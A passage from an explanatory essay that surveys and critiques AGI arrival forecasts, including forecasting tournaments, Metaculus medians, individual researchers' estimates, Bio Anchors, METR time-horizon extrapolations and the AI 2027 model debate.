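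| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had given the four outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%. The superforecasters also underestimated how fast developers would increase the computing power used for training, which raises the cost of the largest training runs. 80,000 Hours notes that those forecasts had already proved wrong.

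The participants were too optimistic about clean energy. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about a thirtieth of what the median superforecaster expected. The errors in the AI forecasts therefore came from something particular to AI, or at least to fields where progress accelerates, and not simply from caution about new technology.

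Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the extended trend either. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a superforecaster's intuition that a trend in AI will soon break deserves less weight than the title "superforecaster" suggests.

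The tournament's AGI forecasts were much later than today's. The median forecast among 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus's definition. Participants also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. Relying on one person's judgment avoids arguments over the definition, but forecasters must then predict Bostrom's standards as well as the future of AI.

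The institute found no significant link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about catastrophic risk by 2100. It did not run that test on AGI dates, but there is little reason to expect a stronger link there. This weakens the case for trusting only the long-range views of the people who did best on the early questions.

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they face the same difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best of them are about level with superforecasters on ordinary questions. They can produce an AGI date in minutes for very little money. However, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that researchers do not yet know how well that skill carries over to less ordinary questions, and the arrival of AGI is one of them.

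### Metaculus

LEAP's organisers choose their experts. On Metaculus, anyone with an account can enter a forecast and revise it whenever they like, and the site combines the entries into a community median that gives recent ones more weight. Its best-known AGI question opened in August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, reproduces the criteria. A single system must be able to do all of the following:

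- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try hard to expose it as a machine;
- assemble a complicated model car, given suitable robotic hardware and the written instructions;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

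In 2020 the median was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours, which would put it around 2070. By early 2025 it had moved forward about forty years. Saved copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) then show it drifting later again:

| Copy from | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
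| August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |

On 15 March 2026 the median forecast was September 2032, according to the copy of that day's page in Longterm Wiki's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

So the site's users moved their date later by more than three years during 2025, a year in which AI progress exceeded LEAP members' forecasts. Some of that delay comes automatically as time passes without AGI, but eight months account for only a small part of it. The number of forecasters on Metaculus also grew from 1,499 to 1,741 between February and August, and an outsider can't tell how much of the shift came from newcomers and how much from people who changed their minds. The same uncertainty applies to the much larger move since 2020.

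An older question on the site sets a lower bar. Anthony (2020) asked when a "weakly general" system would arrive, meaning one that can pass an easier Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen. The tests don't involve a robot. In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median of December 2026. By July 2025 the median on Metaculus was May 2027, and a later copy in Longterm Wiki's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* shows April 2028. The median therefore moved 16 months later in a little over a year, and the crowd still expected such a system in about two years.

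Who takes part probably matters more on Metaculus than on LEAP. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus users are unusually interested in AI, and people who regularly update an AGI forecast are likely to take early dates seriously. In spring 2026 the site's median was about 18 years earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050, even though its definition requires a robot and LEAP's does not. The Metaculus definition is easier to meet in other ways, since it otherwise covers only exams, programming and conversation, while LEAP's requires top-level performance in every desk job. But the 2022 superforecasters used the Metaculus definition and still gave only a 25% chance by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT was released, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to the people and how much to the year.

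Many Metaculus accounts use pseudonyms, so a researcher could record an early date there without starting a race, as in an anonymous survey. But the median doesn't show whether such researchers took part or what dates they entered. The question may stay open until 2199, so scoring won't reveal insincere answers any time soon.

### Samotsvety

Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with a strong record in competitions, published each person's numbers, whereas crowds and large panels hide individual forecasts. Samotsvety (2023) gathered eight forecasts on 21 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT came out, though some later summaries misdate them to January 2026. The team defined the arrival of AGI as the development of a system that can pass a hard Turing test against a person who is better informed than 95% of the population and can consult experts. To pass, the AI must persuade at least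 half of the judges that it is more human than at least a third of the real people. The forecasters knew that this definition was imperfect and agreed to follow its spirit where the literal wording gave silly results.

On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Each also gave the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The average of those years was 2041 and the median was 2038. Six people gave years from 2034 to 2039, and the other two raised the average by giving 2050 and 2060. The lowest chance anyone gave for AGI by 2030 was 20%. The superforecasters in the tournament had given 1% a few months earlier, although they were forecasting Bostrom's verdict and not a Turing test.

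Two members gave no year by which they considered AGI 90% likely. They thought there was a 10 to 20% chance that AGI would never arrive, because some other catastrophe might stop civilisation first. In a footnote, the team also estimates that AGI by 2030 would be about 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan.

The previous Samotsvety (2022) forecast, made only four months earlier, put the chance of AGI by late 2042 at 32%. The new numbers imply about 50% by the same date. The team described its old figures as "a bit lower", which understates the change. It said members had spent more time thinking about the subject and using the newest systems, and now relied less on general base rates and more on imagining how AI would progress year by year.

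Epoch AI, which had asked for Samotsvety's update, rated it the best judgement-based forecast in its review of the field. Samotsvety cautioned that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year, and that members who found AI important may have been keener to take part. Most had also read the same long report on the dangers of power-seeking AI, discussing it section by section over several weeks, and they worried about how far they were hearing only one side's arguments.

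Samotsvety thanks Eli Lifland, among others, for forecasts or discussion, and Lifland later worked on *AI 2027*. Small groups like these share members, reading and friends, so similar dates from two of them are weaker evidence than they would be if the groups had never met.

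## Gut estimates by individual researchers

A researcher who has never joined a forecasting panel may still have a date for AGI in mind, usually a gut estimate based on overall judgement rather than explicit calculation. These estimates tend to rest on guesses about how many ideas AI still lacks, how fast the last few arrived, and which past technology AI most resembles. Most researchers never write these guesses down, but a few have done so in enough detail to show where their dates come from.

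### Counting the missing ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing the danger from advanced AI, thinks AGI probably needs several ideas that nobody has had yet. In 2023 he published his estimates on LessWrong, calling them "butt-numbers" to warn readers that they weren't calculations. By AGI he meant AI that can change the world as humanity has, by learning how to work things out and then using what it learns. He gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45% chance over the following 45 years, with a median of about 2075.

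His main argument is that AI does not become generally intelligent just because nobody can name an obstacle. A bridge stands because engineers worked out how to hold it up, and he sees little evidence that anyone has worked out the equivalent for a mind. Language models do many impressive things, but he thinks this partly shows that those things needed less general intelligence than people had assumed.

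He added that a proper model might start from Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of random events to happen. Suppose that AGI needs *k* more ideas, and that they arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of having them all within *t* years is

*P* = 1 − e<sup>−rt</sup> [1 + *rt* + (*rt*)²/2! + … + (*rt*)<sup>k−1</sup>/(*k* − 1)!]

In an example with invented numbers, one such idea arrives every ten years on average. If AGI needs only one more, the chance of getting it within ten years is 63%. If it needs two, the chance is 26%, and if it needs five, 0.4%. Someone who finds those three cases equally likely should put the overall chance at 30%.

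Not knowing how many ideas are missing therefore doesn't lead to a low probability for the next decade. To reach 3 to 10%, Benson-Tilsen must also believe that several ideas are missing or that they come very slowly. He believes that several are missing, but without great confidence. As for how slowly they come, he thinks most researchers never have an idea of this kind and a lucky one has only one in a lifetime.

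His views have changed little since. In a later comment under his post, he wrote that he still basically agreed with all of it. In mid-2025 he debated another AI safety researcher, Abram Demski, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* He put the chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4%, but didn't give a new median.

Demski gave about a 60% chance that AI able to do almost anything better than people would arrive by 2030. He agreed that some ideas were missing but expected them to be much easier to find. AI companies had already made two large changes to their methods in four years, training models first to chat and then to reason, and a company whose experiment fails can try another. He also used the bridge comparison to support his own view, arguing that steel does not assemble itself into bridges, but bridges become far more likely once people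 set out to build them.

Some later evidence supports Demski. Although he conceded in 2025 that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic logical error, Todd records that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026. But Benson-Tilsen's test was whether AI can come up on its own with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, and proofs of existing conjectures do not show whether it can.

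He names such tests reluctantly, because he thinks a developer could build a system that passes almost any narrow test without the understanding he has in mind. People rely on judgements they can't reduce to a test, as when a jury decides what a defendant intended. Still, the fewer tests a forecaster accepts in advance, the harder it is to show that the forecast was wrong.

### Trends and past technologies

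Ege Erdil, whose 2045 median represented the long-timelines view at the start of 2025, relied more on trends. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide from remote work, and used the chipmaker Nvidia's sales growth to estimate when AI revenue might reach that amount. If Nvidia's sales kept growing at their recent rate, it would take seven or eight years.

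He did not expect them to, because internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. He thought it most plausible that AI's growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling. If growth slows this way and the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take about 26 years instead of seven.

Erdil wrote that the exact percentage did not matter, since any slowdown would put the date decades away. But if the growth rate falls by only 10% with each doubling, the same seven doublings take about ten years. The trend comes from data, but the date depends heavily on a judgement about how closely AI will resemble the internet.

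Erdil reached his figure of twenty years by a different method. If chips kept getting cheaper at the usual pace, $10 trillion a year would by then buy roughly ten times the computing power of all human brains. He thought AI would need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced, because machines have their greatest advantage at tasks that evolution did not prepare people for. By his estimate, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at multi-step online research.

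He also doubted that a software-only singularity would happen soon, in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress speeds up enormously without many more chips. He gave this roughly a 10% chance within a decade and admitted that his arguments against it were "not very strong".

Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, and his dates have moved earlier. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November 2026, he gives a median of 2040 for full automation. He gives a software-only singularity a 10 to 20% chance within three years, at least as high as the chance he used to give it over ten, though he may have defined it slightly differently then. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the three-year chance above 50%. Erdil named this as the main difference between them. It concerns how much AI researchers could achieve with a fixed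 supply of chips, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he thinks current AI is missing little that this requires. He argues that AI can already answer questions in quantum physics that are harder than most office work, so intelligence in that sense is no longer the obstacle. AI still gets confused, makes things up and loses track of long projects, but he takes the growth in time horizons as a sign that these weaknesses could disappear near the early end of his range.

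He allows for later dates because computing power may run short from about 2028, AI may need a better way to learn on the job, and he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything". The date could also come sooner if AI speeds up AI research. How fast that would go is one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, he says, and he thinks nobody else knows either.

Alexander bases his estimate of how fast AGI will spread through the economy on the personal computer, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them. AI has spread faster so far, so he halves the figure and guesses ten years between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He jokes that he also chose ten because experts on the subject wouldn't shout at him too much for it. Most people who give estimates probably feel some of this pressure, but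 few mention it.

Toby Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, suspects that AI keeps passing what looked like the last test, and that there could be one more layer of ability to master or ten. His example is mathematics. Until the twentieth century, mathematicians spent roughly half their time on calculation. Calculators took over that work, and software later took over much of the algebra, but mathematicians still had plenty to do. If AI now takes over proofs, they may still have to choose the questions and invent new theories.

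In July 2026 he said AGI could easily be more than a decade away. The biggest recent gains came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and a model can learn from huge numbers of attempts. To learn to run a café profitably in the same way, he said, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. But Ord could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that when experts disagree for this long, everyone else should spread their probability widely rather than pick a side.

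### Yudkowsky's refusal to name a year

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to warn about advanced AI, declines to give a date. In March 2016 he wrote that he did not know the year, and he made "the much stronger statement that nobody else has good knowledge either". A 2019 forum discussion that began with a question from Riceissa quotes these remarks.

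One of his examples is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who, by Yudkowsky's account, thought useful nuclear power was fifty years away only two years before he oversaw the first working reactor. If someone so close to the work could be so wrong, a confident forecast from anyone else deserves little trust. But one example does not show how often experts make this mistake. Yudkowsky conceded in 2017 that people had also been saying "fifty years" about AI sixty years earlier, when it really was that far off.

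More generally, Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that after the next breakthrough, nobody will know how many more are needed for AGI, so people will be about as uncertain as before and will probably stay that way until AGI is very near. Benson-Tilsen is just as unsure about the number but expresses this as a wide spread of probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks such figures give a false impression of knowledge.

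People who refuse to give a number must still treat some dates as more likely than others when they decide whether to save for retirement or start a ten-year research project. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself, imagining someone holding a gun to his head and telling him to infer his probabilities from his actions. He answered that he seemed to be planning for "between 8 and 40 years", which from 2016 means 2024 to 2056.

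He immediately explained why this was a poor guide to what he believed. Plans depend on what a person can influence as well as on what they expect, and he left out the first eight years partly because he could achieve little in so short a time. He left out the years after the fortieth because he could make new plans later.

A person's choice of project may reveal little about when they expect AGI. Ord points out that a five-year project can be worth starting even if AGI may well arrive first, provided the project would do enough good. Suppose it would do ten times as much good as a project that finishes immediately, but none if AGI arrives within the five years. The longer project is the better choice as long as the chance of AGI arriving in that time is below 90%, so someone who chooses it might think AGI within five years very unlikely or quite likely.

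People who act must have some expectations, as the objection says, but their actions usually give only a loose indication of what those expectations are. That is not a reason to keep their estimates private. Ord agrees that "we don't know" is the best short answer, but he warns that officials may take it as permission to assume whatever suits them. He compares their situation to that of a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan for an early eruption and earthworks for a later one, and it can hardly divide its budget between them without rough probabilities.

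### Information cascades

Many people who have no estimate of their own adopt someone else's. An information cascade occurs when people adopt a belief because others hold it, without checking the evidence. In the 2019 discussion that Riceissa started, one commenter described this happening among people who worked on risks from AI. He thought several had come to expect AGI soon mainly because leaders they respected seemed frightened. He compared them to a herd running from a jaguar that most of its members haven't seen.

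He had noticed the same thing at British railway stations. When a train is cancelled, only a few of the fifty waiting passengers can read the board showing the new platform, but soon all of them are walking there. Following them is usually sensible. But he had also been the first person off a train at an unfamiliar station, guessed which way to walk, and found everyone following him.

An invented example shows how much evidence a cascade can hide. Ten experts judge in turn whether AGI is near, starting from even odds. Each has one piece of private evidence, which points to the right answer two times out of three, and hears what the earlier experts concluded.

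The first two experts each have evidence suggesting that AGI is near, and both say so. Together, their evidence makes the odds four to one in favour. The third expert's evidence suggests that it is not near, but this only cuts the odds to two to one, so she also says that AGI is near. Everyone after her is in the same position and says the same, whatever their own evidence suggests.

The correct odds are four to one, because only the first two of the ten opinions carry any information. Someone who treated all ten as independent would put the odds at 1,024 to one.

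Real experts do not copy one another so completely, but even partial overlap matters a great deal. Suppose that *n* estimates are equally reliable and that the errors in any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent estimates. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.8. A thousand experts with the same correlation would still count for slightly less than two.

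Nobody knows how correlated AGI forecasts are, but several forecasters have described how much they rely on others. Demski said in his dialogue with Benson-Tilsen that his median depended on whom he had talked to most recently. It was decades away after he talked with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talked with Kokotajlo. Reading *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, had also made Demski more confident of an early date. Counting Demski and Kokotajlo as separate votes for AGI by 2030 would therefore count some of the same reasoning twice.

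Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works. Within the group, he favors Eli Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's, partly because he can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a chip shortage would not slow progress. One commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought found it hard to separate their own opinion from deference, because they had formed it by talking to so many people.

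Experts who copy one another also disagree less than their evidence warrants, which makes them look too certain as a group. Ord treats disagreement among experts as a sign of how uncertain the date is, so a reader who follows his advice should use a range at least as wide as the experts' estimates suggest.

None of this proves that early dates spread through a cascade. Benson-Tilsen has noticed that people who expect AGI soon give many different reasons for it. They may have settled on the conclusion first and found reasons afterwards, or several good arguments may support it. In the 2019 discussion, people rejected a rumour that MIRI's staff had taken their dates from Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The writer who made the herd comparison pointed out that Yudkowsky had published his reasoning at length, and worried most about leaders who kept theirs private, because their followers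 could not check it.

### Scoring a gut estimate

A gut estimate shows what one informed person believes and, if they explain it well, what evidence should change their mind. It can also be unstable. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), a researcher raises his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. He describes his guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that more thought could easily change them again.

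Forecasters can test their judgement by making bets that settle long before AGI arrives. A bet can be shown to be wrong, whereas a cautiously worded comment can convey a strong opinion without that risk. The mathematician Daniel Litt once offered three-to-one odds in a bet about AI and mathematics. A person who offers those odds against an event expects to make money only if its chance is below 25%, so the bet implies that Litt thought the chance was lower than that. In Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he says he now expects to lose. He also concludes that he had misjudged even the models that already existed, although he thinks this showed more in the mood of his comments than in their literal claims.

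Forecasters can also publish predictions for the coming year. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) is by a METR employee who made a set on 14 January 2026 and found by February that those about software engineering were much too conservative. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports on predictions with low and high ends for what AI would achieve by the end of the year. AI reached one low end in July, when several systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including on its hardest problem. It had not yet reached the high end for games, which was to produce ten hours of excellent text adventure from a one-paragraph request.

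Checks like these can reveal why a forecast was wrong. Todd traced his own low forecasts to two mistakes. He had assumed that the faster progress since 2024 would partly fade. He had also misread test scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, though both are doublings. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

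Erdil also gave Patel predictions for 2027 that critics can check. He expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI falls well short of this, 2040 will look somewhat early, and if it does much more, 2040 will look late. Either result would be only indirect evidence, since AI could master games and laundry and still be unable to run a company.

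Repeated estimates allow another test without waiting for AGI, because good forecasters should not be able to predict which way their own probabilities will move. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 but feels sure that next year's news will raise it to 40% should say 40% today. If the forecaster thinks a rise to 40% and a fall to 20% are equally likely, 30% is right. This rule applies to the chance of AGI by a fixed year, not to the median date, which tends to get later as years pass without AGI.

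FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts that prominent researchers had made more than once. Everyone in the comparison who changed their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. This suggests that they had been slow to adjust, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they were all reacting to the same few months of news. The author had also moved his own date earlier and felt he already knew which way he would move it next. Expecting a change in a particular direction was a reason to make it immediately.

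## Dates calculated from explicit models

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggested a formula for calculating when AGI will arrive but never put his own numbers into it. Forecasters who build explicit models, by contrast, list the quantities they think the date depends on, choose a value for each and calculate the result. The values may still be guesses, but a reader can change one and see how far the date moves, which isn't possible with a gut estimate.

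### From computing power to a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, completed a report usually called Bio Anchors. The report forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which she defined as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20 to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes Ajeya Cotra's method. She estimated how much computation a human brain does, and then how much it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a neural network that does as much. Nobody knew how efficiently such a network would learn, so she spread her probability across several estimates of the training computation. The lowest was based on the computation one brain does while growing up, and the highest on the computation done by all brains in evolutionary history. Most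 were far above the roughly 10<sup>23</sup> operations OpenAI had needed to train GPT-3, then the most advanced model. She then projected how quickly algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and developers would raise their spending, to find the year when developers could afford the computation they needed. Her median was about 2050.

Yudkowsky objected that a machine need not work the way a brain does, so the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to how much the machine will need. By his later account, he told Cotra that neither of them knew when AGI would arrive, but that if she insisted on hearing which way her estimate was off, he would say the date was too late.

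Cotra's defenders replied that her method was bad but better than the alternatives, and her forecast of training costs held up well. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Cotra's defenders also note that Yudkowsky, who declines to name a year, made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. If that bet counts as a forecast, it may be as far off as Cotra's.

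In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander concludes that Ajeya Cotra's forecast was about twenty years too late, mainly because of one input. Her projections of spending and chip prices were close, but she estimated that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. She based the 30% mostly on a single paper about progress in matching AlexNet, an early image-recognition network.

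The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can move a forecast by more than a decade. Effective computation is raw computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI needs 10<sup>12</sup> times as much effective computation as GPT-3 used in 2020, and that raw computation doubles every year. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective computation grows 2.6-fold annually and reaches the target in 2049. If they improve by 200%, it grows sixfold and reaches the target in 2035.

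A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests another explanation. Social pressure and a sense of what sounded reasonable may have largely fixed the answer beforehand, in which case Cotra would have offset a correct figure for algorithms by adjusting something else. The commenter does not accuse her of deception and does not know which explanation is right. This kind of error would be hard to detect, because a modeler with many uncertain inputs has many ways to make a surprising answer look respectable. But Cotra published her inputs, which allowed Alexander to find the faulty one.

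By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. In November 2026, now working at METR, she said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). As "naively" indicates, she was describing where a simple extrapolation leads, not giving a new median.

### Extrapolating time horizons

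Many newer forecasting models start from what AI can already do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced a measure of this called the time horizon. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and then give the same tasks to AI models. For each AI model, they fit a curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

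A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

If horizons keep doubling at a constant pace, the time until they reach a given target is

waiting time = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target horizon / present horizon)

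The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons. The table starts from the 27-hour horizon at 50% success that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. Their current estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, and METR's original estimate was seven months. A working year is about 2,000 hours.

| Target | Doubling time | Doublings | Waiting time | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
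| 2,000 hours | 3.6 months | 6.2 | 22 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | 7 months | 6.2 | 43 months | Mid-2030 |
| 6,000 hours | 3.6 months | 7.8 | 28 months | Spring 2029 |

Tripling the target adds only six months, but a doubling time twice as long would double the wait. A forecaster can therefore be quite wrong about the target or the starting point and still get a similar date, but needs to be nearly right about the doubling time.

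The pace at which time horizons grow is measured better than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

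Measurements of a single model can be much noisier. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses a 12-hour horizon with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months, apart.

Even if the past pace is measured well, it may not last. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been getting quick gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, by giving it a growing share of their computing power. Once that share is large, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast period runs through 2027.

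### What a long horizon would mean

The dates in the table are for a test score, not for AGI. The LessWrong post *The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects that METR's original tasks were all precisely specified and had answers a computer could check. The tasks required little choosing of which problem to work on or noticing that the instructions were wrong.

In November METR added some tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

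Equal steps on the time-horizon scale can also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the usual assumption that equal proportional increases are equally hard works fairly well. This is reassuring for extrapolations that start at 27 hours, although nobody has a set of year-long tasks on which to check the assumption.

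Companies' records of their own work give shorter horizons than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, puts benchmark-based horizons at 80% success at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Starting the formula from a horizon 33 times shorter adds five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. The critique also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks would predict, which is a more serious problem for the forecast than the 18-month delay.

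OpenAI's published figures are a little kinder to the trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time the task needs | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In both March and October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. Between those months, success at each length rose by a little over twenty points, equivalent to roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, which is close to METR's pace. Performance on real work may therefore be following the trend at low success rates while falling behind at 80%, the level at which a company might stop checking the results. The average also hides differences between kinds of work, with success in October ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25%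 for writing the code that serves models to users.

### The "least bad" model

The scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 with a model that estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, partly by extrapolating time horizons. This milestone is slightly more demanding than the automated coder. A critic who writes as titotal examined the model in detail that summer and found very little evidence for much of it.

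He mainly criticized the assumption that each doubling might come faster than the last. He thought that no data supported the accelerating curve and that the authors had chosen its shape arbitrarily. The shape greatly affects the forecast date. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The wait for a 2,000-hour horizon is then 17 months, compared with 22 if every doubling took 3.6 months. The doublings also never take more than 36 months in total, however many there are. The horizon therefore passes every finite target, even a billion hours, within three years, so accepting such a curve rules out a late date whatever the target is.

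Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland defended including some acceleration in the model, arguing that the skills needed for very long tasks overlap, so going from a 100-year horizon to a 1,000-year one is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. Lifland had given such acceleration a 45% chance in the original model. He conceded that without it, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, though he still put the chance above 10%.

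Titotal also objected that the authors had overridden their own data. A curve fitted to past scores on RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks, levelled off at 0.5, and they replaced it with a forecast based on judgement. Their answer is convincing on this point, because reference solutions to those tasks already scored 1.0, so the fitted ceiling was too low.

They conceded other points and apologised for promoting a graph that did not closely match the model's typical path. They promised corrections and paid titotal $500. But they still called the model the "least bad" one available and challenged others to build a better one.

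One reader objected that if a curve is very sensitive to small changes in its inputs, and the authors pick the inputs that feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland admitted that he had probably tuned the inputs to his existing beliefs to some extent, though he had tried not to. He added that the work had changed his and Kokotajlo's dates, which would be unlikely if the model only restated what they already believed. The least bad model available is worth publishing so that others can correct it, but its date may still deserve little trust.

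### New inputs in 2026

The group replaced that model with the AI Futures Model in December 2025 and has revised its inputs several times since. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the change came from METR's revised tasks and its tests of new models, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

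Another part of the change came from Kokotajlo's judgement. He had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the plain formula, this removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. The longest 80% horizon that April was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every four months, it would reach one year (2,000 working hours) in autumn 2029. His median is more than a year earlier because his model includes accelerating growth and AI's help with AI research.

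The authors also gave a little weight to conversations. Some company researchers they respect expected automated AI research even sooner than the authors did, and said so both in public and in private. The authors did not mention any of them giving notably earlier dates in private than in public.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become somewhat less confident in their main input, time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they acknowledge that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for dates. Perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

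An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the amount above 1:

waiting time = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

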